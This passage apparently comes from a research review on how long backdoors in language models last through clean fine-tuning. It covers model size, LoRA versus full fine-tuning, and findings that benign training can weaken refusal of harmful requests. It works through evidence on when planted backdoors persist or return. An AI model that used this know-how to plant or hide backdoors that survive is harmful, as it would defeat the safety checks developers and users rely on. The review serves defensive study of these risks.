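A model that learns the clean task better may move further from its original behaviour. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA on either instructions or recent news, and measured forgetting by how poorly the tuned model predicted the original model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. Forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell.

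Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of updates, T. With the constants grouped together, the formula is

**forgetting = S − K × [(a/P)^α + (b/T)^β]^ρ**

The term in brackets shrinks as P or T grows, so forgetting rises towards the ceiling S. For the instruction data, α was about 0.035, β about 0.147 and ρ about 7.7. With unlimited updates, doubling P would close about 17% of the remaining gap to the ceiling.

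P is the number of parameters in the adapter. Kalajdzievski varied P by changing the adapter's rank from 8 to 256, while keeping the model the same size. The formula therefore describes how forgetting changes as more parameters are trained in one model, and it does not predict that a 70B model will forget more than a 7B one. Kalajdzievski suggests that larger models forget more because they fit the new data better, but this is an inference from a single model.

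One result from this study is a closer parallel to backdoors because it concerns a trained behaviour. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. After fine-tuning with the smallest adapter, it refused 24 when trained on news and 16 when trained on instructions. The news articles were not examples of complying with harmful requests, so training can evidently weaken a behaviour without directly contradicting it, although 50 requests is a small sample.

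Luo and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that larger models forget more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model family, on five new tasks in sequence, including simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models' general knowledge and reading comprehension. Their forgetting score is the average percentage drop from the starting score.

| Model | Knowledge, before → after | Reported forgetting | Reading, before → after | Reported forgetting |
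|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% → 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 18.0% |
| 1.7B | 28.7% → 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 3B | 30.0% → 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 7.1B | 33.1% → 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 26.8% |

Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started with higher scores. On four-choice knowledge questions, all four models ended close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model with the highest starting score lost the most.

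Subtracting the 25% chance score from the scores before and after training, as in the retention formula for backdoors, removes the evidence that larger models forget more. By this measure, the largest model forgot the least on both the knowledge and reading questions, which all have four choices. On knowledge, the three smaller models retained no measurable part of their above-chance scores, and the largest retained about 8%. On reading, the models retained 19%, 29%, 27% and 34%, from smallest to largest.

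A high starting point therefore explains a larger fall in points, but is no reason to expect a smaller share to survive. Results from the 7B coding agent suggest the opposite for backdoors, since versions that started with a stronger backdoor kept more of it.

### Ordinary forgetting across model sizes

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, carried out a more systematic comparison. They pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 100 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned all of their weights on 12 kinds of text. Without any pretraining text in the mixture, the rise in loss on the original data followed

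**rise in loss = A × D^β / N^α + E**

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and N is the model size. The exponent α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81, so a tenfold increase in size divided the first term by between 2 and 6.5. For 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the fitted law gives a rise of about 0.68 in the smallest model and 0.11 in the largest.

This is strong evidence that larger models forget less when fine-tuned with sensible settings, but the learning rate varied with model size. Bethune and colleagues set the fine-tuning learning rate to one-thirtieth of the peak pretraining rate, so it was about 0.00003 for the three smallest models and 0.00001 for the two largest. The lower rate may account for some of the larger models' advantage.

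The amount of new training relative to model size also matters. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that forgetting in the Pythia family fell from 3.1 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss, at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones received fewer per parameter. They too showed forgetting when trained for longer. A short run of training on clean data can therefore make a large model's earlier behaviour look more durable than it is, although this may make little difference to a developer who uses the same post-training data for every model.

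Harmon and colleagues studied current practice more broadly, using 12 public tests to compare almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly before and wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. This reveals losses that an average score can hide when the model also learns to answer other questions. Larger models usually forgot slightly less, both when developers specialised a base model in code or mathematics and when they gave an instruction-tuned model a little reasoning training. With heavy reasoning training, no single factor explained the results.

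Some of what seemed to be forgetting in that study was a failure to answer in the required form. For example, a model specialised in code could give the right answer inside a program. The model could still have the knowledge, just as it could still have a backdoor that had been suppressed.

Other comparisons found no general benefit from size. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families by size and found no consistent trend for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. In *RL's Razor*, larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size SFT improved performance on the new task while reducing it on the old ones.

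A backdoor may be more like a memorised example than like general knowledge. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) compared four sizes of an image classifier. The largest forgot hard examples somewhat more slowly, but size made little difference for examples of medium difficulty.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning with LoRA often leaves in place a backdoor that full fine-tuning would weaken. Luong and Chen tested this in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), using LLaMA and two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They planted backdoors with attack success rates (ASRs) above 95%, then trained the models on clean classification data. The table shows LLaMA's ASR after this training, for a backdoor with a rare-word trigger.

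| Clean task | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 34% | 100% |
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 99.6% | 100% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 100% | 100% |

Across all three models and both kinds of trigger, full fine-tuning never left a higher ASR than LoRA did. But it almost always failed to remove the backdoor when the clean data came from the grammar task, where the ASR stayed above 98%. Luong and Chen had planted those backdoors using sentiment data, so the clean task differed from the planting task. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to help mainly when the clean data resembles the planting data.

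The usual explanation for LoRA's weakness is that its low rank limits what it can change. Luong and Chen argue that the strength and direction of the update matter more. In their analysis of a simple linear classifier, the clean answer wins on a triggered input once the multiplier applied to the LoRA update exceeds

**(ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)**

Here σ_pre is the maximum strength of the original weights, and σ_Δ is the maximum strength of the update. ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor influences the answer, and ρ_eff measures how much more the update supports the clean answer than it responds to the trigger. If the original weights are 20 times as strong as the update and the two ρ values are equal, the multiplier must exceed 20.

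Experiments on LLaMA fit this account. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished LoRA update, the ASR stayed near 100% at first, then fell sharply, but very large multipliers also reduced accuracy on clean text. When they also trained the update to support the clean task more strongly and to avoid the original weights' main directions, the ASR on film reviews fell to 2.3%.

A strong update of this kind can outweigh a backdoor without erasing it. This would fit what happened in the 70B Llama models, where pirate training suppressed backdoors that later returned.

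At a fixed rank, LoRA trains a smaller share of a larger model. For a square weight matrix of width d, an adapter of rank r has 2dr trainable weights, compared with d² in the original matrix, a share of 2r/d. At rank 64, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 halves the share from about 3% to 1.6%. Using the same rank for every model size could therefore make backdoors in larger models look more durable. But a small adapter can still change a model substantially, so halving the share does not necessarily halve the forgetting.

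LoRA does not always preserve more of a model's ordinary knowledge than full fine-tuning does. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematics, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

### Which explanations researchers have tested on backdoors

The evidence that starting strength and gradient overlap affect persistence comes from experiments on actual backdoors, mainly in one 7B coding agent. Luong and Chen also tested their account of LoRA on backdoors. None of these experiments establishes that the factor it tested changes with model size in a way that makes backdoors last longer or fade faster.

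The evidence on spare capacity and interference comes from ordinary knowledge and artificial tasks, as does the idea that better learning of new data causes more forgetting. These explanations may not apply to backdoors, because clean training data can reinforce ordinary knowledge but not the response to a rare trigger. Bethune and colleagues found that including just 1% pretraining text in the fine-tuning data prevented most forgetting. If that text contained no poison, it would reinforce grammar and common facts but not the backdoor.

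The planted preferences of Graf and colleagues followed the opposite trend from ordinary knowledge, which is one reason to doubt that the results carry over to backdoors. Measuring gradient overlap throughout clean training, in several sizes of one model family, would test the interference explanation directly on a backdoor. The measurements from the three coding agents cover only the start of clean training.
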